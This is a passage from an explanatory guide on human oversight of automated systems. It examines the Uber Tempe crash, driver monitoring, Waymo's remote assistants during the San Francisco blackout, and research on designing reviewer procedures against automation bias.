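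Better sorting also helps only if it changes what happens next. In a randomised British trial, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*) used AI to move suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. This made no significant difference to the lung cancer pathway, and they advise against using AI to reorder the queue in this setting. Before buying software to reorder its own queue, an operator should check that the wait for a reviewer is what delays the final action.

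## Supervising automated vehicles

A car keeps moving while its supervisor decides what to do, whereas a radiologist can put a difficult scan aside and ask a colleague. Supervising an automated vehicle can mean three different jobs. A driver or test operator may have to watch the road constantly and take over without being asked. A driver may be free to look away until the car requests help. Or a remote worker may answer requests from a car with nobody at the wheel. These jobs roughly match levels 2, 3 and 4 on the scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, although test operators also sit in cars designed for higher levels.

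| Role | What the person sees | Time to act | Who drives meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching driver or test operator | The road and the car's display | Often a few seconds, perhaps with no warning | Software, until the person steps in |
| Driver on call | Anything, until the car requests a takeover | About ten seconds in a planned handover | Software |
| Remote assistant | Live views from the car and its question | As long as the car can safely wait | Software, though the car may be standing still |

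Only the watching driver is expected to find hazards that the software has missed. The other two depend on the software to detect when human help is needed, much as someone who reviews alerts depends on software to flag an image.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in detail.

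The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case the hazard was a false alarm, and to leave the operator to take control. After that second it still did not brake hard, because the design allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent a crash, not if it could only make one less severe.

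The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact and needed 2.1 seconds to stop, and the streetlights were bright enough to show the woman crossing. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. But the software recognised the emergency too late for anyone to stop the car, so the operator had to notice the danger unprompted.

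She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing had happened. The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the habit of paying too little attention to a system that rarely fails.

Uber had also removed most of the safeguards that could have made up for an inattentive operator. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more test cars. The second operator had mainly recorded unusual events on a laptop, but could also have watched the road, and their presence would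 have reminded the driver to do the same.

A camera pointed at the operator throughout, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who broke the ban on phones, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Uber kept records only of the checks that found something, so nobody could work out how common phone use was. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

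The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency as contributing factors. This division of blame seems fair, because the operator broke a clear rule and Uber had made one person's attention almost the only protection against a known weakness of its software. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two operators in each car, kept Volvo's safety systems on and limited speed to 25 mph. It also installed a camera system that alerted the operator and notified a supervisor whenever the operator looked away for several seconds.

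### Keeping drivers attentive

Many ordinary drivers now have a similar job, constantly supervising partial automation that steers the car and keeps its distance from the one ahead. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people, half of whom had a Volvo that could keep itself centred in its lane. After a month, drivers using that feature were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as at the start. The group was small, but the increase is consistent with the vigilance research and with the case of the Tempe operator, who had made 73 uneventful trips.

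Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. Some cars measure small forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. A camera aimed at the face can detect when drivers look away or close their eyes, and the car can then warn them and eventually slow down. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. It rated eleven poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. It based the ratings on the design of the safeguards, not on crash counts.

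Even a perfect driver-monitoring camera can't detect whether a driver has understood what they are looking at. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Yet 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A monitoring camera would have classified these drivers as attentive. Cameras are still useful because a driver looking at a phone is even less likely to react, but a car that passes its driver-monitoring test may still have a driver who won't intervene.

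Regulators have found the same weakness on public roads. The NTSB had already blamed inattention and overreliance on automation for crashes of partially automated cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, longer than the Tempe operator would have had. NHTSA concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given what Autopilot allowed them to do, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. These figures don't show how often drivers intervened successfully, because those cases rarely produce a crash report.

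Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate. In October 2025 it began investigating reports that Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a more capable supervised system, had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes.

### Taking over on request

A driver on call doesn't have to watch for hazards, so the difficulty shifts to the handover. The car has to detect early enough that it is approaching its limits, and the driver then has to stop whatever they are doing, look at the road, work out what is happening and act.

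*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies, mostly done in simulators. Drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, if they had not practised a takeover, or if the request was visual, without a sound or vibration. They responded faster when the situation was urgent.

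Basing the amount of warning on the average takeover time is unsafe because some drivers take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, gave drivers in a simulator non-urgent requests to take over and let them do so when they felt ready. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of the slower drivers may have been careful and might have hurried in an emergency, but a short deadline would have forced them to act before they were ready.

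In another simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. A test that measures only how long drivers take to touch the wheel therefore makes handovers look safer than they are.

United Nations rules for automated lane keeping require the car to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over in a planned handover before it begins stopping. Ten seconds is well above the average response time, but below the longest in Eriksson and Stanton's study. The car therefore needs a safe way to continue or stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond in time. Without one, safety depends on the driver, as it did on the operator in Tempe, even though the driver is allowed to look away.

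### Answering a driverless car's requests

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its operator employs remote assistants to advise it. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, the car can send a request to an assistant, who looks at the scene and suggests a path around the lorry. The car's software checks the path against its sensor data, then follows it at once, follows it later or rejects it. In one example from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the path an assistant had suggested.

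In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used such workers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares their replies. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, which makes it impossible to judge how much their vehicles rely on people. The companies did disclose some details of how the work is organised:

| Company | Where assistants work | Whether they can move the vehicle | One-way transmission delay |
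|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 milliseconds, at worst 500 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only at 2 mph, to get a stopped car off a fast road | Median 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 milliseconds |

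Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. For every company in the table, the vehicle's software normally stays in control while it waits for an answer. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora lorry must remain safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

Markey's office worries that a long transmission delay could leave an assistant giving advice based on an outdated picture. Delay matters much less for advice than for remote driving, in which a person steers by the picture, because a car receiving advice still handles braking and collision avoidance. Waymo's American and foreign delays differ by a tenth of a second, far less time than an assistant needs to read a question. The total time from request to answer averages "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to Markey, which gives no exact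 figure or worst case.

Quick advice can still be wrong. The companies said that their software would reject dangerous suggestions, but Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The case shows that the software's check and the assistant's judgement can fail together, though it doesn't establish how often this happens.

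About 70 Waymo assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and roughly half of the workforce is in the Philippines. Waymo told Markey that its ratio of assistants to vehicles was confidential, but these figures imply about 43 cars per assistant, or fewer if part of the fleet is parked. Assistants wait in a pool and answer one request at a time, so nobody watches 43 cars at once. Waymo says the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies.

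Such a pool works as long as few cars need help at the same time. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 people could answer 210 requests a minute, enough for each of 3,000 cars to send one about every 14 minutes.

Help can come quickly when one car is in the way. During the response to a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer needed to move a Waymo. He got in after about 30 seconds and, with the company's help, switched off the automation and drove the car into a garage in nearly another minute. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the episode lasted under three minutes.

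### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. A car sometimes also sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, a timeline of the day. Signals began failing around noon, and for the first few hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots. Service resumed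 in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, not only those where a car was waiting for an answer about a dark signal. The total also includes repeat stops by the same car.

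San Francisco officials described the effects of the stalled robotaxis at a hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported that emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said that responders had to move many of the cars and had become "a default roadside assistance". Waymo told the commission that it knew of only two cars that first responders had moved. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that more than 60 cars were moved by hand, but Waymo's own staff may have moved most of them.

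Within days of the blackout, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but the outage had caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Like fog that triggers many alerts at once for an alert team, the blackout caused many cars to request confirmation at the same time. Each unanswered request also left a car in the road, where it could hold up others.

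Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power outage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said the problem should have been obvious in advance because "California loses power all the time" (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). She also called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*).

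Waymo's timeline partly supports Koopman. The company kept its service running for almost an hour after requests had clearly exceeded normal levels. Waymo said it did not cancel trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, a reasonable aim in a blackout. But it could have stopped accepting new trips while it completed existing ones.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible cause. He points out that robotaxis were blocking one another, so answering their requests in the wrong order could have made the jam worse. An assistant might tell the third car in a line to proceed while the first was still waiting. He wrote soon after the event and presented this as speculation, and Waymo has not published the order in which it answered requests. Smith also says that a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits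 for an answer, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4. On that view, the remote assistant is part of what makes the car able to drive, so Waymo can't treat a slow answer as a mere inconvenience.

### What regulators did next

In January 2026 Waymo refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). It disclosed the 1,593 stops three weeks later.

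In April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles. It began drafting them in 2024, before the blackout, but several provisions address what went wrong. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can order cars to leave or avoid an area, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV can also now limit the size of a company's fleet, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

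The rules also require companies to report immobilised vehicles, and whether several were immobilised at once. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a vehicle as immobilised only if it is stopped in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. More than 96% of the long stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on by itself, so those stops would not count. A car could block an intersection for ten minutes while waiting for an assistant and never appear in these reports. To detect an overloaded remote team, a regulator would need to know how long cars wait for assistance.

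The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for tougher standards during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, Pho (2026) reported a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

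In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### Fewer questions, more decisions by the car

After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars there to expect dark signals. At the March hearing, its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

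The second change replaces many small human decisions with one large one. Previously, an assistant was in the loop whenever a car waited for confirmation at a crossing. Now people are on the loop and apply a setting in advance. This prevents the backlog and should help if a disaster also disrupts the mobile network. Waiting for confirmation was also dangerous, since a car stopped in an intersection can hold up an ambulance.

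The drawback is that nobody checks each crossing. At a dark intersection, a police officer may be directing traffic, or other drivers may not be taking turns. If the software handles one of these situations badly, every car in the marked region could make the same mistake, and no assistant would be there to notice the first one.

The protection Waymo has given up depends on how often assistants told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If they did so once in 1,000 requests, dropping 7,000 requests would allow about seven crossings that a person would have stopped. If they almost always agreed with the car, the confirmations were mostly nominal oversight, and dropping them removed little protection. Waymo logs every interaction between assistants and cars, so it could calculate this rate, but it has not published it.

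A company can also keep the human check and reduce the number of cars that need it. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Running fewer cars leaves some people without a ride, possibly when buses and trains have also stopped. The company also has to start reducing the number before the queue of requests grows, because cars already carrying passengers cannot all leave the road at once.

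Waymo will probably need both approaches. Marking a region works for a blackout because cars face much the same problem at every dark traffic signal. After an earthquake, one car might face a cracked road and another a fallen wall, and each would have good reason to request help. No single instruction could cover every case, so the company would need more assistants at short notice or fewer cars on the road.

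## Designing the reviewer's screen, procedure and working conditions

A human check, such as making an automated car wait for an assistant, is worthwhile only if the person sometimes prevents a mistake. How often reviewers catch mistakes depends partly on what others decided before the shift, such as what the screen displays and what a reviewer has to do to disagree with the system. Most of these choices take staff time, and the evidence for some popular ones is mixed.

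### Deciding what the reviewer is for

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* advises organisations to decide the purpose of oversight before designing it. The purpose could be to find errors, explain decisions or let people contest them. Adding a person without a clear purpose can do harm, because people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, even if that human changes nothing.

Reviewers can easily end up doing the task themselves instead of overseeing the AI. In workshops that Faas and colleagues held in 2025, most of the 12 participants, who all had experience of marking student work, re-marked the answers the AI had marked. One participant blamed the layout, which looked like the exams they used to mark. Several felt useless or bored, while one who aimed to stop students from failing because of an AI error had a better experience.

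The participants then designed their own screens on paper. They sorted the answers so they could concentrate on borderline fails, odd answers or cases where the AI was unsure. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each answer, and one separated finding errors from fixing them, so that reviewers would not drift back into marking. Faas and colleagues drew twelve considerations from this and from a theory of what makes work satisfying. Because the considerations can conflict, they are offered as points to think about. For example, telling reviewers how many cases they have left unchecked is useful feedback, but it may push them to check everything. Nobody tested whether the paper designs helped people catch more errors.

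A screen without an "accept" button suits a reviewer on the loop, who picks a few of many outputs to check. If nothing may happen until a person decides, as at an alert desk, the screen needs a button for each answer, and each should take the same effort to use.

### Whether to show the score

Showing reviewers the machine's confidence score seems an easy way to signal when they should slow down. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested software for breast cancer care and found that when the AI's confidence was low, participants trusted and agreed with it less and took longer over the diagnosis.

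This helps only if the low scores fall on the wrong answers. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people often take a confidence score at face value. To correct for misleading scores, reviewers would have to learn over many cases how often each score is right, which they can't do if they seldom hear the outcome. A score also doesn't help them catch errors that the software makes confidently, and probably makes those errors harder to challenge. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with an AI, the displayed confidence poorly predicted whether they switched answers.

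An operator can instead use the score to decide which cases people see and in what order, and leave it off the screen. Hiding it takes almost no effort, but reviewers lose a cue that is sometimes right. The order can also reveal the score, as the "normal" label in the list of scans did in the German study by Eisemann and colleagues. One compromise from the workshops was to show the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise instead of for each answer. Similarly, an alert desk could show how often each camera's alerts have been correct.

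### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some designs make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions and borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, where checklists do a similar job. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

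| Correct answers | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much better with forcing than without it, but still worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than simply waiting. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing, a loss that offset most of the gain from forcing when the AI was wrong.

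Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a design. Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

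People who judge first may also abandon a correct answer once they see the AI's wrong one. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was right about the first two and wrong about the third. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them gave the right final answer, not clearly more than the 34.2% in the other group.

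A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. People who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but only until they saw its assessment. About 30% of each group then answered correctly on all three cases the AI had got wrong. Answering first also did not help the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' *Who Goes First?* (2022) recognise the AI's mistakes.

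The independent answer is therefore the valuable part, and asking the same person to reconsider tends to waste it. Agudo and colleagues suggest giving disagreements to a third party. *Beyond AI advice* tested a version of this by recombining more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets. In this version, a person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person use the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

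The tie-breaking method was more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice, which is a problem for anyone whose main aim is to catch the AI's errors. People who disagreed with wrong advice stuck to their own answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time, probably because the same cases were hard for everyone.

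It would also take a lot of staff time at an alert desk. If 95% of alerts are false, a good reviewer will disagree with the software on nearly all of them, and each disagreement would go to a second person. The desk also can't fully hide the software's answer, because reviewers see only images the software has flagged. Mixing in some unflagged images would weaken that cue but add to the work.

### Evidence and explanations

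Reviewers can reject an alert only if they have evidence against it. Gaube and colleagues point out that the evidence has to be available, and that the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A tight crop of a suspicious object cuts out the innocent explanation if it is elsewhere in the picture. A few seconds of earlier video may show whether a person climbed a fence or unlocked a gate. An earlier picture for comparison can help too, as it did in the Aberdeen screening study. But more material takes longer to examine, so the most useful context should be on the first screen and the rest a click away.

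Software can also explain its answer, for example by drawing a frame around what it detected. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A frame around a supposed phone makes checking easier, because the reviewer can look inside it and see that the object is a wallet. With a written account of why two faces match, the reviewer still has to compare the faces. Frames can also lead reviewers to miss things elsewhere in the image, as happened with the airport screeners who overlooked knives.

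Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. The EDPS also warns that explanations tend to describe how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal when a case is beyond the system's capabilities.

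An explanation's content seems to matter. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. But *Beyond AI advice* looked at 16 experimental conditions with explanations and found no clear sign that people became better at telling good advice from bad. The meal experiment can't show whether explanations help, because every participant who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation.

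A team should probably build an explanation only if it points to something a reviewer can check in a second or two. The explanation should appear after the reviewer has answered, and the team should test it on cases where the software is wrong before relying on it.

### Reasons and doubts

Many procedures make disagreeing harder than agreeing. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its assessment needs a second person to validate the change. This extra step gives officials a reason not to object. They agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Much of that agreement may be about inmates the system correctly rates as low-risk, so the figure does not prove that officials follow it blindly.

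The simplest remedy is to require a reason for either answer. The reason should be short, such as a choice from a list ("animal", "staff member", "person climbing fence"), because people who have to write a sentence hundreds of times will start pasting the same one. At five seconds each, reasons for 1,200 alerts take 1 hour 40 minutes. The case for this remedy is mostly common sense, and its benefit may be modest, since forcing designs have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that most reduce overreliance often frustrate people.

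Reviewers also need a way to say that they don't know. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. When they had to confirm or change the AI's wrong assessment, 25 of the 150 went along with it, 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose "medium". In a real case, an official's answer of "medium" might look like a decision although it settled nothing.

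An "unsure" answer should therefore send the case to a named person with more time, evidence or authority. The operator has to pay for that person's time and watch for reviewers who use the option to get rid of difficult work. Without the option, unsure reviewers have to guess, and the record will not distinguish their guesses from their firm judgements. Confidence is also worth recording because an unsure reviewer is the most likely to give up a correct answer when an AI disagrees. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave an answer, rated their confidence from one to five, and then saw a different answer from an AI. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the person or the AI was right.

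### A second reviewer and separate evidence

Two people can review a case in sequence, with the second checking the first one's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. The EDPS says sequential review promotes accountability and suits decisions that can wait, while parallel review encourages independent thinking.

A second review can catch far fewer errors when the reviewer sees the first one's answer. Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, wrongly accepts 20% of false alerts. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's answer and goes along with it half the time, the share that gets past both rises to 12% (20% × (50% + 50% × 20%)). The operator pays for two reviews and the file contains two signatures either way, but half of the second reviews now add no independent check. Even with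 blind review, the true figure will usually be above 4%, because some images are hard for everybody.

People may defer more to a colleague than to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second opinions on scans from 220 women after seeing a first opinion from an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the researchers sometimes hid the source of the first opinion, so the AI's mistakes may just have been easier to spot. In Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, a label had the same influence whether people thought it came from a person or a computer. Neither result suggests that it is safe to show a second reviewer the first answer.

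If the second reviewer receives only cases that the first one accepted, they will soon work out what the first reviewer decided, even if the screen hides it. An operator can prevent this by mixing in some cases that the first reviewer rejected, which also gives those cases a second look. Someone also has to be responsible for the final decision. Gaube and colleagues mapped oversight of a hiring system and found a risk that each of two overseers would leave the problem to the other.

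A second person looking at the same picture can't correct an error that depends on something outside it, so the operator can require separate evidence before any action that is hard to undo. A written rule is not enough, as the British inspectors' findings on face matches showed. The software could block a case from moving forward until someone has entered the evidence and its source, which must not be the original image or anything derived from it. This takes minutes per case, and the operator will sometimes fail to act on a correct alert because nobody can find other evidence for it.

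### Time, training and authority

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) returns to the experiment with 28 pathology experts and measures how strongly the AI's estimates influenced theirs. The AI's estimate counted for almost as much as the one the expert had given two weeks earlier without help, and for more when time was short. A hurried reviewer is therefore partly repeating the AI's answer. Other studies the paper cites conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, so an operator should test different time limits with its own reviewers. The EDPS notes that judging whether a photograph shows a driving offence takes longer than confirming that it shows a driver.

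Money is probably better spent first on giving reviewers more time per case, and then on extra breaks, because in the airport studies the pace of work seemed to matter at least as much as the length of a session. Letting reviewers stop when they are tired and rotating them between tasks cost little and make the work less monotonous.

Experience can make reviewers less likely to follow the AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable only 23.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% without the AI. The most experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. However, each figure comes from only 30 readings, and very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues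 often followed wrong ratings. Years in a job can also be a misleading guide, as the passport officers showed, so it is better to choose reviewers by testing them on the actual task.

Training should include cases in which the software was wrong. The EDPS cites research showing that people who encounter such failures in training are less prone to automation bias. Just telling people that the software makes mistakes does less. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images of cells with help from an AI that was wrong about one kind of image. People who were warned misclassified 32% of these images, and people who were not warned misclassified 35%. The warning helped more in a later phase, which tested whether people had picked up the AI's bias. The error rate was then 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who had not, compared with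 6% for people who had never had the AI's help.

Reviewers also need regular practice without the software, because they may otherwise lose the ability to judge a case alone. Half an hour of practice in a ten-hour shift takes 5% of their time. If the practice uses old cases with known answers, including plenty of the software's errors, it can also give them the feedback that ordinary work lacks. Faas and colleagues suggest showing reviewers what their interventions have achieved, such as how many AI errors they have found.

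None of this helps if reviewers get into trouble for using their judgement. Poland's employment service used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, and its advisers could overrule it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to people on welfare, staff had targets for the number of notices, and many approved them without a proper review. Employees also tend to follow their employer's wishes even without an explicit target. In European Commission experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from an unfair one, and tended to put the company's interests first.

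An operator can give reviewers real authority by dropping penalties for rejecting alerts and by not rewarding speed alone. It will then have to accept some wrong rejections made in good faith. It should judge reviewers by how often they are right on cases with known answers, not by how often they agree with the software.

### An intruder-alert desk, before and after

Suppose a security firm uses software to monitor cameras at business premises overnight. In a ten-hour night, the software raises 1,200 alerts, 60 of which show an intruder. One operator checks them all. The screen shows a still image with a red frame and a score, such as "Intruder: 94%", and one click sends a guard. The operator has to write an explanation after dismissing an alert that scored above 90% or sending a guard to one that scored lower. The firm also cuts the operator's bonus for every alert that waits more than ten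 seconds.

The operator spends about eight seconds on each alert and soon learns to confirm those that score above 90 and dismiss the rest. Suppose 200 alerts score above 90 and 40 of them are real, while another 20 real alerts score lower. Guards then make 160 wasted visits, and the operator misses 20 intruders. This oversight is nominal, because the firm would get the same result by setting the threshold at 90 and employing no operator.

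In the redesign, the firm removes the score, the frame and the penalties. The first reviewer sees the full camera view, a ten-second clip and a list of people expected on the site that night. They choose "intruder", "no intruder" or "unsure" and tap a reason, which takes about 30 seconds in all. If they choose "intruder", a guard sets off immediately, because the desk can still call the guard back.

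The first reviewer marks 200 alerts as "intruder" or "unsure". A second reviewer, who can't see the first reviewer's answers, checks these and 100 alerts that the first reviewer dismissed. A shift leader takes the 120 that still look suspicious and spends about two minutes on each, looking for evidence outside the clip, such as a door sensor, another camera or a call to the owner. The desk calls the police only if the leader finds such evidence. Three people share the work, swap roles during the night and each spend half an hour on old cases with known answers.

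| Per night | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 2.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Blind second reviews | None | 2.5 hours |
| Looking for separate evidence | None | 4 hours |
| Practice and feedback | None | 1.5 hours |
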